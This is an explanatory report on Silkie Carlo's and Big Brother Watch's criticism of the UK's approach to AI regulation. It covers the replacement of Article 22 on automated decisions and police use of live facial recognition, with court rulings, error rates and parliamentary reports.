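# Silkie Carlo's criticism of the UK's approach to AI regulation and data law

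## Silkie Carlo, Big Brother Watch and the laws in dispute

Silkie Carlo criticises the way the UK government regulates artificial intelligence and personal data. She is the director of Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns on privacy and civil liberties. The non-profit, non-partisan group investigates public bodies and companies, briefs members of Parliament and sometimes goes to court. Carlo became director in January 2018, as Big Brother Watch (2017) had announced the month before. She came from Liberty, an older human rights organisation, where, according to Big Brother Watch's *Our team*, she led a programme on technology and human rights and launched a legal challenge to mass surveillance powers. Before that, she worked for the official legal defence fund of Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who leaked documents about mass surveillance. She came to AI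 law through her work on surveillance, and her examples involve police cameras, fraud checks and shop doorways far more often than chatbots.

Carlo says she has monitored "countless" police deployments of facial recognition in London since 2017. In 2024 she and Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the Metropolitan Police had stopped after a mistaken match, took the force to the High Court. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, ruled against them, and both claimants said they would appeal.

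### Carlo's three claims

Carlo's position is that AI needs binding law, that people need protection from decisions made by machines alone, and that live facial recognition should not be used on the public. The evidence that she holds these views in quite these terms is stronger for some than for others.

Carlo is not known to have called in general terms for binding law, meaning rules that Parliament has debated and courts can enforce, where Britain has relied on guidance. The closest thing is a letter of 24 July 2024 to two ministers in the new Labour government, which she signed alongside people from eight other organisations and which appears in Statewatch's *UK: Call for "serious, meaningful protection"* (2024). The signatories argued that statutes strictly control what police do with DNA and fingerprints, that no UK law even mentions facial recognition, and that this is the wrong way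 round, since a camera can measure a face from a distance without the person knowing. They welcomed the government's plan for AI legislation and held up the EU's AI Act as the example to follow. The letter is narrower than a general call for binding law, because someone could agree with all of it and still accept guidance for uses such as hospital scheduling software.

Carlo's December 2024 City A.M. column, reprinted by Big Brother Watch as *Labour’s Data Bill could open the floodgates to AI* (2024), attacked a government bill that she thought would weaken "the few safeguards we currently have" against automated decisions. She called the UK's laws on what she terms machine governance "some of the most ill-equipped in Europe". This is the closest she comes, in her own words, to the broader complaint about missing laws.

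Carlo's wording on live facial recognition has changed. In 2023 she called for "an urgent stop", parliamentary scrutiny and a wider public debate, as Biometric Update's *British lawmakers call for pause on use of live facial recognition* reported. After losing in court in April 2026, she said in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment* that the cameras "should be reserved for the most serious cases rather than used to scan millions", a strict limit that still allows some use. The two statements can be reconciled, since she could want a halt now and a narrow exception in whatever law follows. In court, she and Thompson did not argue that the technology is unlawful in principle. "Should not be used on the public" is therefore a fair summary of her view of routine scanning, but it overstates her position if it means a ban without exceptions.

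Carlo's objection also covers private companies. In Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026), she described the facial recognition company Facewatch's business as "a pre-crime mass surveillance system".

### Whose words

Several people speak for Big Brother Watch, so attributing a view to the group is different from attributing it to Carlo, even where the two very probably agree. Carlo's own words are those she publishes under her name and those quoted from her in press releases. Her signature on a letter shows that she accepted the text, not that she wrote it, and joint letters tend to say what every signatory can accept.

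The group's briefings are less directly attributable to Carlo. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Data Protection and Digital Information 2.0 Bill* (2023), a long paper published in May 2023 against the government's data reform, names no author and lists Carlo and a colleague, Susannah Copson, as contacts, so its arguments are the organisation's. Comments by other staff are not Carlo's own either. When the Metropolitan Police began a trial of handheld facial recognition with 100 officers in November 2026, the quoted response from Big Brother Watch (2026) came from Jasleen Chaggar, its senior legal and policy officer.

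Holgate and Farbey had no reason to doubt that Carlo knew a great deal about how the cameras operate in London. But they found that she "plainly adopts the role of an advocate", and they refused to admit the opinions that made up most of her main witness statement. Advocacy is more or less her job, but it is still a reason to check her figures against the police's.

### Personal data and automated decisions

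Most of the laws in dispute are data protection laws, mainly the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit and has since amended. Both apply to personal data, which the Act defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable living individual". This includes a name on a parcel and a loyalty-card number, since the shop can trace the number to a customer.

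The 2023 bill would have made that definition depend partly on whether the organisation holding the data could reasonably identify the person at the time. In its briefing, Big Brother Watch warned that a camera which scanned a face, found no match and deleted the image at once might escape data protection law altogether, because the operator would never have known whose face it was. The Act that passed in 2025 left the change out.

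Special category data is personal data that gets extra protection because misuse can do particular harm: data on health, ethnicity or religion, for instance. A receipt for bread with a loyalty number on it is ordinary personal data, while a pharmacy's record of someone's insulin reveals an illness and falls in the special category. A face can be either. A holiday photograph is normally ordinary data, but once software measures the face in order to work out who it is, the measurements are biometric data and the stricter rules apply. (The law on policing has its own term, "sensitive" processing, for much the same idea.)

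If software refuses an online loan application and no employee looks at it, the decision is solely automated. If the software gives the application a low score but a loan officer reads the file and is free to lend anyway, the officer makes the decision. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, since replaced, restricted solely automated decisions that had serious effects. The distinction is less clear when the officer simply follows the software's suggestion, and much of the legal argument is about how much attention a person has to pay before the decision counts as theirs.

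The examples in Carlo's column include an algorithm that the NHS uses in deciding who gets an organ transplant, the exam regulator's use of automation to grade A-levels, and government software that flags people as possible fraudsters. The grading comes closest to a decision by machine. The fraud flag triggers an investigation, and if people carry it out, they may well make the decision. Her examples show that software influences serious decisions, but they don't all show software making them, and the protections she was defending mostly depend on that difference.

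### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition scans the faces of passers-by in real time and looks for people the police want to find. It differs from retrospective facial recognition, in which police search for a face from existing footage after a crime, and from the operator-initiated kind, in which an officer photographs one person with a phone to check who they are. At a Metropolitan Police deployment, on the account that Holgate and Farbey give, it goes like this:

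1. Officers choose images of the people they are looking for. This is the watchlist. Software turns each image into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face.
2. A camera films the street. The software finds each face that comes within range and makes a template of it too, using measurements such as the distance between the eyes and the length of the jawline, to take the examples in the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*.
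3. The software compares the passer-by's template with the templates on the watchlist and produces a similarity score.
4. If the score passes a threshold that the police have set in advance, the system raises an alert. If it doesn't, the system deletes the passer-by's template immediately and blurs the face on the officers' screens.
5. After an alert, a trained officer looks at the two pictures, judges whether the match is plausible and decides what to do about it.

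How often this goes wrong depends largely on two settings. One is the threshold. According to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, it can be set from 0 to 1, and the system disregards any score below it. The Metropolitan Police used 0.6 until mid-2024 and has used 0.64 since 25 July of that year. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people who are on the list.

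The other setting that affects false alerts is the size of the watchlist, because each extra face on it could resemble a passer-by by chance. In tests by the National Physical Laboratory at a threshold of 0.6, about one passer-by in 60,000 set off a false alert with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The force's watchlists averaged 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025. Its results on the street have still been better than the test figures, with one false alert for every 33,435 faces from January to early September 2024.

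Error rates in this debate are easy to misread because one side tends to divide errors by faces scanned and the other by alerts. Commenting on a trial on the London Underground in August 2026, Carlo said that earlier British Transport Police trials had "a 100% fail rate" because they scanned over half a million faces and produced one alert, which was a misidentification (Big Brother Watch, 2026). Dividing that one mistake by the number of faces gives an error rate below 0.0002%. POST gives 0.0003% for the Metropolitan Police in 2024–25, when 10 of 2,077 alerts were false and the true ones led to 962 arrests. By that measure the transport police's system was, if anything, slightly less error-prone, but it found nobody. Carlo's figure is good evidence that those trials achieved nothing, but it doesn't show that the software often confuses people.

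The law on automated decisions becomes relevant to facial recognition when an officer decides how to act on a match. The Home Office's factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), maintains that the technology "is not automated decision making" because officers always decide how to use a match. Carlo, by contrast, wrote in her column that some forces use AI cameras "to decide whether to stop and question members of the ...". The Metropolitan Police's written policy favours the Home Office's account. It forbids officers from treating an alert as an automatic reason to approach someone, and does not accept an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. But it also sets a general expectation that officers will engage with the person after an alert.

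In February 2024, the cameras near London Bridge matched Thompson with an image of his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He proved his identity with a copy of his passport photograph on his phone. The officers did correct the software's mistake, but only after it had led them to stop him. That seems to be the strongest version of Carlo's point, and it holds even if the Home Office is right about who formally made the decision.

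### Chronology

- July 2022: The Conservative government introduced the first Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the DPDI Bill), which set out to loosen the data protection rules inherited from the EU.
- 8 March 2023: The government published a second version of the DPDI Bill, which built on the first.
- 29 March 2023: The government published its AI white paper, "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", on the date given by Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*. It relied on existing regulators in place of a new AI law.
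- May 2024: Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called a general election on 22 May. The parliamentary session ended two days later with the DPDI Bill unfinished, and it fell.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act came into force. Its prohibitions, which include limits on police use of live facial recognition, applied from 2 February 2025; they do not bind the UK.
- 23 October 2024: The new Labour government under Keir Starmer introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which revived much of the DPDI Bill. This is the bill Carlo attacked in her column.
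- 19 June 2025: The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act, with its provisions taking effect in stages.
- December 2025: The Home Office began consulting on a legal framework for facial recognition. The consultation closed in February 2026.
- May 2026: In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, ministers confirmed that the framework would form part of a Police Reform Bill, as Computer Weekly reported.
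- 20 July 2026: Andy Burnham became prime minister, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*. He replaced Starmer without a change of governing party, and so took over the promise of a facial recognition law along with the Act that Carlo had opposed.

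## The objection to regulating AI without a new law

Britain had no statute written for AI when the Conservative government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023. Ministers chose to put forward five principles rather than propose one: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a bad outcome and have it put right.

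The principles had no legal force of their own. Existing regulators would interpret them, each in its own field, and there would be no new AI regulator. If a bank used software to turn down loan applications, for example, the financial regulator could work out what it means for a lender to be fair, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could look at how the bank handled the applicant's data. A government team would monitor the arrangement and look for risks that regulators were missing. Ministers expected to ask Parliament later to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to the principles, but they would drop the idea if the arrangement worked without it.

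That duty would have been modest. It would have required regulators to think about fairness, but it would not have required any company or government department to be fair, or given anyone a new right to complain.

The government mainly worried that rigid requirements would hold back businesses and slow the state's response to changes in the technology. It also argued that the risk depends on how AI is used. A chatbot that summarises a long article can do far less damage than the same chatbot giving medical advice, so a single rule for chatbots would probably be too strict for summaries or too lax for medicine. Ministers called the existing law a "complex patchwork" and accepted industry's complaint that the lack of common rules created uncertainty, which the principles were supposed to reduce.

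In February 2024, ministers responded to the consultation on the white paper in a document with the same main title, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). They offered £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills and asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. They also accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They said the government would legislate once it was confident that doing so was right.

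This was a real change, but it did little for the people Carlo writes about. A law for the developers of the most powerful models would not obviously touch a fraud-detection algorithm in a benefits office. Labour kept the same narrow target. In the King's Speech of July 2024 it promised to seek legislation on those developing the most powerful models, and one witness told a parliamentary inquiry, in a transcript that UK Parliament published, that the government had described the scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". More than two years after the promise no AI bill had appeared, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. (The planned law on police facial recognition is a separate project.)

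### What Carlo and her group object to

Carlo does not appear to have commented on the white paper under her own name. She did write about the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. She argued in a Telegraph article, *AI is not just a future problem*, that a government cannot use AI to monitor millions of people's social media posts for "mistruths" and remain a liberal democracy. The summit was about safety, she wrote, but "there is no safety in a world without liberty". She objected to what the state was already doing with AI, which a summit on the dangers of future models did not address.

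City A.M.'s *We've had dangerous AI with us for decades* (2023) accused the government of a long-standing fascination with "AI Armageddon", of failing to protect people from present harms, and of legislating in a way that would leave them more exposed to the threats from AI. Big Brother Watch reposted the article under the name of its team, so it is safer to attribute the view to the group than to Carlo. Computer Weekly reported that the group also signed a civil society letter criticising the summit.

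Big Brother Watch criticised the white paper most fully in its May 2024 evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that examines government spending. It pointed out that the government had admitted that "intervention is needed" but had then proposed no legislation. It complained that ministers wanted regulators to consider "lighter touch options, such as guidance or voluntary measures". That phrase comes from a July 2022 policy paper, not the white paper, though the white paper takes much the same approach.

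By then the group had already backed an alternative. In June 2023 about 30 organisations and individuals signed the Public Law Project's *Key principles for an alternative AI white paper* (2023), which a legal charity coordinated. Big Brother Watch signed as an organisation, and Carlo's name does not appear. The signatories were mostly concerned with public authorities, and they wanted duties in statute:

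- A public body that uses AI to make or support a significant decision would have to tell the person affected, list the tool on a public register and publish an assessment of its risks. The government had a standard for recording such tools, but compliance was optional.
- Developers and users of AI tools would have clear legal responsibilities, including checks for discrimination at each stage.
- The public would have a say before government deployed a new tool.
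- A specialist regulator would audit public bodies' tools and help people to get redress.
- Parliament would ban uses of AI that threaten fundamental rights, and would do so in primary legislation, meaning an Act that both Houses have debated.

The signatories insisted on primary legislation because they wanted any ban to go through a democratic process. But they did not list the uses they would ban, and most of the disagreement would be about which uses to include. Big Brother Watch was more specific a year later, when it told the Public Accounts Committee that the government should not use live facial recognition at all. That position is stricter than Carlo's April 2026 statement, which left open its use in the most serious cases.

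In its May 2023 briefing on the DPDI Bill, Big Brother Watch argued that if organisations were confused about data sharing, the government should give them better guidance and leave the legislation alone. In that case, a binding law already existed for the guidance to explain. The group seems to think that guidance can help people follow a rule but can't replace one. This claim is narrower than "AI needs a law" and easier to defend.

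### "Magical thinking"

The government also relied on the white paper to present the DPDI Bill as safe. The bill would have allowed more automated decision-making by replacing Article 22. Public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies affect equality, so the government published an equality assessment alongside the bill on 8 March 2023. As Big Brother Watch quoted it, officials accepted that more automated decisions "could perpetuate inequalities" without further mitigation. They said this mitigation would come from the approach to bias in the forthcoming AI white paper, and from other reforms that would "enable" organisations to test their software for bias. The group thought it irresponsible to legislate on the strength of plans that did not yet exist, and called it "magical thinking".

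The complaint's timing is slightly off. The white paper came out on 29 March, so by May the group could have read it and said whether it was adequate. That would have made the complaint stronger, because the white paper's fairness principle had no legal force and the other reforms, at least as the assessment described them, would have let organisations test for bias without requiring it. A court could not have enforced the white paper's principles against an organisation that skipped the tests.

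Principles like these could probably still have helped a little, since most organisations would rather not discriminate, and regulators who share an idea of fairness may enforce the existing law more consistently. But in the same assessment, officials acknowledged that the people in charge of the automated A-level grades had taken precautions against bias, and that results still differed by race and sex because different groups of pupils attend different schools. If real precautions failed there, a non-binding request for precautions is weak mitigation. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, went further in March 2024, warning that the bill's proposals undermined the white paper's principles. Big Brother Watch quoted this warning to the Public Accounts Committee.

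The government could have given a better answer by citing the Equality Act 2010. The Act already prohibits discrimination by companies and public bodies that serve the public, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Its weakness is that somebody has to suspect discrimination and then prove it, often when the software's owner keeps its workings confidential. Big Brother Watch argued that Article 22 spared people this burden by preventing software from making most serious decisions. The DPDI Bill never became law, so nobody knows how much inequality it would have caused, but the assessment was poorly reasoned and the group was right to criticise it.

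### AI in government departments

Most of the group's cases come from the public sector. The biggest in its evidence to the Public Accounts Committee was a plan, then a clause in the DPDI Bill, to let the Department for Work and Pensions make banks search every customer's account for signs of benefit fraud and error. The banks would have run automated scans using criteria that the department kept secret, and passed on the details of any flagged account. Big Brother Watch said that the policy was aimed at nearly 23 million people, and that a mistaken investigation could leave an innocent claimant without money for food or heating. The group argued that the plan met none of the white paper's five principles, although the qualities it listed (transparency, explainability, fairness, contestability and redress) cover only three of them.

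The bank plan is good evidence that non-binding principles do not restrain a determined department. It is weaker evidence for a new law, since the plan was itself proposed legislation. An AI Act that limited departments might have helped, but a later Act could override it, and a government with a majority can usually pass one.

Another case concerned a government unit that looked for disinformation online. According to the group's own investigation, the department responsible spent over £1 million on contracts with Logically, a company that uses AI to monitor the internet, and the reports included ordinary criticism of ministers and their policies. It is hard to see which sector regulator would have stepped in. The white paper's model makes most sense for banks or medicines, where a specialist regulator already knows the business and can punish companies. The argument from sector expertise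 is much weaker for government departments, which mostly answer to general bodies such as the ICO.

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, is a more neutral source than a campaign group. In a March 2024 report that Big Brother Watch cited, it found that the government's effort to bring AI into public services lacked a coherent strategy and robust oversight. Big Brother Watch recommended putting legislation in place before considering AI for the public sector at all. Taken literally, that would delay spam filters as well as fraud scans, which the finding doesn't justify.

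### The case for using existing regulators

Even without a new AI law, data protection, equality and human rights law apply to AI, and they have worked. In 2020 a court ruled under existing law that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. The argument for flexibility also remains fairly strong. Anyone drafting a statute in early 2023 would have been thinking of chatbots, but by 2026 parliamentary committees were writing about AI agents, which are programs that plan and act with little supervision.

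Regulators may need money more than new powers. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work covers AI and none dedicated to it. In February 2026, regulators warned Parliament that statutory powers alone would not deal with the harms. The £10 million offered in 2024 would give each of the 13 less than £800,000 if split equally. A new AI regulator would also need funding and scarce technical staff, and it might well take them from existing regulators.

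Existing rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know that software was involved in a decision. A person who loses a benefit and gets an ordinary letter about it has little reason to ask about an algorithm. If disclosure is voluntary, the body with the most to lose from a complaint decides whether to tell them. The case for a binding duty to tell people is therefore stronger than the case for a single regulator or a long list of bans, and the duty would also cost relatively little.

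### Parliament's committees and the letter of December 2026

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its inquiry had lasted more than a year, with over 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee called the law "patchy and confused". It found that people often do not know when AI affects them, and that large developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks.

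The committee proposed heavier duties for riskier systems, prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights, and bans on some uses. A public consultation would decide which uses to ban, and the committee's suggestions included software that infers emotions and, as Rijo reported, very powerful AI that could escape human control. The statute would set out broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. This approach addresses much of the government's argument about rigidity, because a law can be binding without fixing every technical rule in advance.

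The committee was less impressed by foreign examples than Carlo's fellow campaigners were. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country has an approach to AI law "that is fit for purpose". That includes the EU, whose AI Act the July 2024 letter had presented as the model to follow.

A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It warned that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests these models, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and cannot insist on seeing a model before its release. The committee also recommended a framework of digital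 rights, but most of the ten gaps it identified concern the developers of powerful models, so ministers could fill nearly all of them without changing welfare algorithms.

Carlo put her name to a much broader demand in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the digital rights group published on 1 December. She and nine others asked Andy Burnham for an AI bill that would, at minimum:

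1. place mandatory obligations on everyone involved in AI, from development to use;
2. prohibit AI technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights;
3. guarantee an independent regulator with enough power and money to do its job;
4. ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the UK has signed but not ratified;
5. contain no exceptions that would reduce the protection of people's rights.

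By signing, Carlo committed herself to binding law for AI in general, which she did not do in the July 2024 letter on facial recognition. The demands leave most of the hard drafting to ministers, and the signatories do not say which technologies they would prohibit. The last demand is difficult to apply as written, because the right to privacy already allows interference that is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Carlo's own position that live facial recognition should be "reserved for the most serious cases" would need an exception of some kind.

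The government's reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was due by 14 November. The signatories wrote that it had not arrived, and as of 5 December 2026 there was no known public reply to the committee's report or to the letter.

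## The objection to wider automated decision-making

Until 2026, UK data protection law put one general limit on letting software make serious decisions about people. Big Brother Watch and Carlo campaigned unsuccessfully against loosening it.

### Article 22 and its replacement

Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect, and missing out on a job is similarly serious. The law firm Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the old wording, which had three exceptions. An organisation could leave the decision to software if this was necessary for a contract with the person, if the law required or authorised it and laid down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consented. The conditions for special category data were tighter.

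Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this with four articles:

- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. As before, only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects count.
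- Article 22B keeps a bar on solely automated decisions that use special category data. The exceptions are explicit consent, or a decision that a contract or the law calls for and that also serves a substantial public interest. Organisations also may not base solely automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes, such as fighting crime, for which they need not weigh their own interests against the person's.
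- Article 22C requires safeguards for every solely automated significant decision. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and enable them to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, what counts as a similarly significant effect, and how the safeguards should work.

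The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

Most of this came from the DPDI Bill. The clearest difference is in ministers' power over the safeguards, which the earlier bill would have let them vary, according to Big Brother Watch's 2023 briefing. Under the Act, ministers can add safeguards, fill in detail and rule that a particular measure isn't good enough, but they cannot amend Article 22C.

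### A loan refusal under both sets of rules

Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan based on the applicant's income and postcode, and no employee looks at the application. Under the old Article 22, the lender needed an exception to decide this way. It would probably have argued that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract, or put a consent box on the form. The applicant could have disputed whether automation was "necessary", since an employee could have read the file. Even if an exception applied, the applicant could ask for human intervention and contest the refusal.

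Under the new rules the lender doesn't need an exception, because neither income nor postcode is special category data. It needs only an ordinary legal ground for using the data, such as its legitimate interests, and the safeguards in Article 22C. If the software had also used the applicant's medical history, the lender would have to meet the much stricter conditions in Article 22B.

So this applicant might well get the same refusal and the same chance to challenge it under either regime. But the applicant can no longer say no to an automated decision in advance, and the lender no longer has to work out which exception it is using. The change probably matters more where the old exceptions were difficult to meet than in consumer lending, where lenders could often rely on the contract.

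Whether someone gets the safeguards depends partly on what counts as a solely automated decision. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, excludes software that only applies a rule a human has already set. On that reading, a program that rejects everyone below a fixed income may not be making a "decision", while one that weighs income against postcode is. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, which Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* describes, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score bought from another company could itself be a solely automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. UK courts may take that ruling into account, but it does not bind them.

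### From a general bar to a general permission

Big Brother Watch's main complaint is that the reform reversed the default rule on solely automated decisions. The old law prohibited them with exceptions, and the new one permits them with exceptions. The group made this argument in 2023 and repeated it in its *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), which lists Jasleen Chaggar, not Carlo, as the contact.

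Neither the regulator nor the government disputes that description. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the regulator wrote that the Act moves the rules "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government's description of a "more permissive framework". The disagreement is about whether the safeguards make up for the lost prohibition.

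Big Brother Watch doubts that the safeguards will work, partly because people may not find out that software made a decision about them. The old law required organisations to "notify" a person of certain automated decisions authorised by law. Article 22C requires measures that "provide the data subject with information". In its 2023 briefing, the group worried that an organisation could wait for people to ask, or meet the duty with a general line in a privacy policy. If so, people would have no reason to use their rights.

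The wording of the Act gives some protection against the reading that a general privacy policy would be enough, since the information must concern decisions "taken in relation to the data subject". The regulator seems to agree, since its draft guidance, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, calls for information about the particular decision and not a repeat of the privacy notice. But the Act sets no deadline and does not explicitly require a personal explanation. The Public Law Project asked Parliament to add both.

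A more basic problem is that an organisation may not realise it is making automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many of those automating recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without the safeguards. An employer that thinks its recruiters make the decisions will not tell rejected applicants that the decisions were automated. This finding is better evidence for the group's worry than the change from "notify" to "provide", although it also suggests that many employers were ignoring the old rule.

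### Postcodes, race and the burden of complaint

Ministers said that keeping the restriction on special category data would reduce the risk of discrimination. Big Brother Watch replied that ordinary data can act as a proxy for protected data. A postcode can indicate race, and a name or occupation can indicate sex. The lender in the example never asks about ethnicity, but if its software gives lower scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods, it may refuse applicants from one ethnic group far more often than others.

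The objection is right, and the group could have made it more strongly. Sex and age are not special category data, so software can use them directly without triggering Article 22B. The 2025 briefing understates this gap by giving sex as an example of special category data in its passage on policing. The Equality Act still prohibits discrimination on grounds of sex and age, but the reform removed a rule that applied whatever data the software used. The mitigation ministers chose covers only part of the risk they had acknowledged.

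In *Data Use and Access Bill*, a joint letter to the MPs examining the bill, Marcus, Chaggar and colleagues (2025) developed Big Brother Watch's earlier point about the burden of proving discrimination. Chaggar signed for the group; Carlo did not sign. The signatories argued that an organisation used to have to consider the law before it automated a decision, but now weaknesses in its safeguards may emerge only after it has started making decisions about people. They cited a Dutch case in which British claimants successfully challenged automated dismissals and pay-setting by the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and warned that the same workers could lose such protection in the UK.

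The letter's argument is mostly persuasive, but the signatories overstated one part of it. They claimed that people who object to the use of their data would have to prove that their right to object prevails, but under Article 21 of the UK GDPR, the organisation has to demonstrate compelling grounds for continuing to use the data. The person still has to notice the problem and start the process, which is a burden, particularly for someone who has just lost a job.

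### Ministers' powers and the police

Big Brother Watch called the powers in the 2023 bill "some of the most extraordinary Henry VIII powers" it had ever seen. The Act's limit on changing the safeguards weakens this criticism somewhat, but ministers could still narrow what the safeguards cover without changing their text. If ministers declared that a ten-second glance at a screen was meaningful human involvement, decisions made that way would no longer count as solely automated, and neither Article 22B nor Article 22C would apply to them.

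Ministers said they needed the powers to provide legal clarity as technology changes. Big Brother Watch thought that courts rather than politicians should interpret the law. Both Houses must approve any regulations, but the group pointed out that MPs last rejected regulations under this procedure in 1978. A power to clarify is reasonable enough, since "meaningful" is vague and case law is thin. It would be easier to defend if the Act set a minimum that ministers could not go below.

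Separate rules in the Data Protection Act 2018 apply to the police. These changed in much the same way, but they give ministers an express power to amend the statutory definition itself, which is a Henry VIII power in the strict sense. The police may use sensitive data in solely automated decisions if the law requires or authorises the decision, with no separate public interest test. Big Brother Watch expects forces to read "authorised by law" broadly, as it says they have done with live facial recognition.

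Police can also skip the safeguards, including the duty to provide information, where this is necessary to avoid harming an investigation or for several other reasons. A human reviewer must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The government explained that telling suspects about an automated decision could tip them off. That is a good reason for delay in some cases, but the Act does not require the police to tell the suspect once the risk has passed, or specify what must happen if the reviewer finds a mistake. The group's claim that police could make automated decisions on ordinary data "without limitation" is still too strong, because the safeguards apply whenever the exemption doesn't.

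The intelligence services have the loosest test. Their rules on automation do not apply to a decision if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody takes that opportunity. Big Brother Watch compared this unfavourably with a cookie banner, which requires a click.

The group did welcome Article 22A for making clear that a decision is still automated if an official merely rubber-stamps it, a clarification it had long wanted. The benefit is smaller than it would have been under the old prohibition. As the Public Law Project pointed out, the regulator's guidance already required human involvement to be meaningful, and a rubber-stamped decision on ordinary data is now lawful anyway if the safeguards are in place.

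### Carlo's column

In her City A.M. column, Carlo warned that the bill would "open the floodgates to secretive automated decision making in public life" and quoted the government's human rights memorandum, *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), to support her case.

Carlo's quotations are accurate but incomplete. She wrote that the bill aimed at "authorising ADM (automated decision-making) for all purposes". In the memorandum, the words "subject to stringent safeguards" immediately follow that phrase, and the same paragraph mentions the restrictions in Article 22B. She also wrote that the government considered greater risks to privacy and equality "justifiable" if they helped "the economic wellbeing of the country". Officials had written "justifiable and proportionate" and relied on the safeguards as well as the economic aim.

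A reader of the column would therefore think that money was the government's only justification, which it was not. But "stringent" is too strong a word for four safeguards that mostly restate existing ones. Another passage in the memorandum would have supported her argument better. Officials expected most of the extra automated decisions to come from private organisations, and reasoned that these would generally raise no human rights concerns because such organisations are not part of the state. That may be correct under the European Convention on Human Rights, but it is little help to someone whose application a company's software has rejected.

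Her examples are less secure than her quotations. Most of them don't clearly involve the rule that she was defending:

- Organ transplants: Carlo wrote that the NHS uses algorithms "in" decisions about who should be offered an organ, which leaves open how much clinicians decide. If the software did decide alone, it would be using health data, so the restriction on special category data would still apply. The bill was not a clear threat here.
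- Fraud flags: an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged about 200,000 people for investigation over housing benefit, according to Big Brother Watch. That is a serious failure, but the department says that humans are involved in its decisions, and if that involvement is meaningful, Article 22 did not apply. The Public Law Project gives a better hypothetical case, in which software suspends somebody's benefit while an investigation is pending.
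- A-level grades: this is the best fit. An algorithm lowered the grades of many disadvantaged pupils in 2020 without using special category data, so Article 22B would not restrict a repeat. But Article 22, then in its EU form, was already in force in 2020, and it did not prevent the episode.
- Police cameras: even if the software alone decided whom to stop, Article 22 would not have applied, because the police have their own rules. The same goes for Carlo's example of software that helps to decide on prosecutions.

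Restoring the old Article 22 would not have helped people when software influences a decision but a person makes it, because that article, like its replacement, applied only to fully automated decisions.

### The replies, and the amendments that failed

The government argued that wider automation would raise productivity and growth, and that the safeguards would protect people. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister who took the bill through the Lords, told peers that the clause was meant to ensure meaningful human involvement, so that people's futures were "not being decided by an automated machine". The Public Law Project, which quotes her, objected that the clause did nearly the opposite. It was right, because the safeguards in Article 22C are there for decisions that machines may now make.

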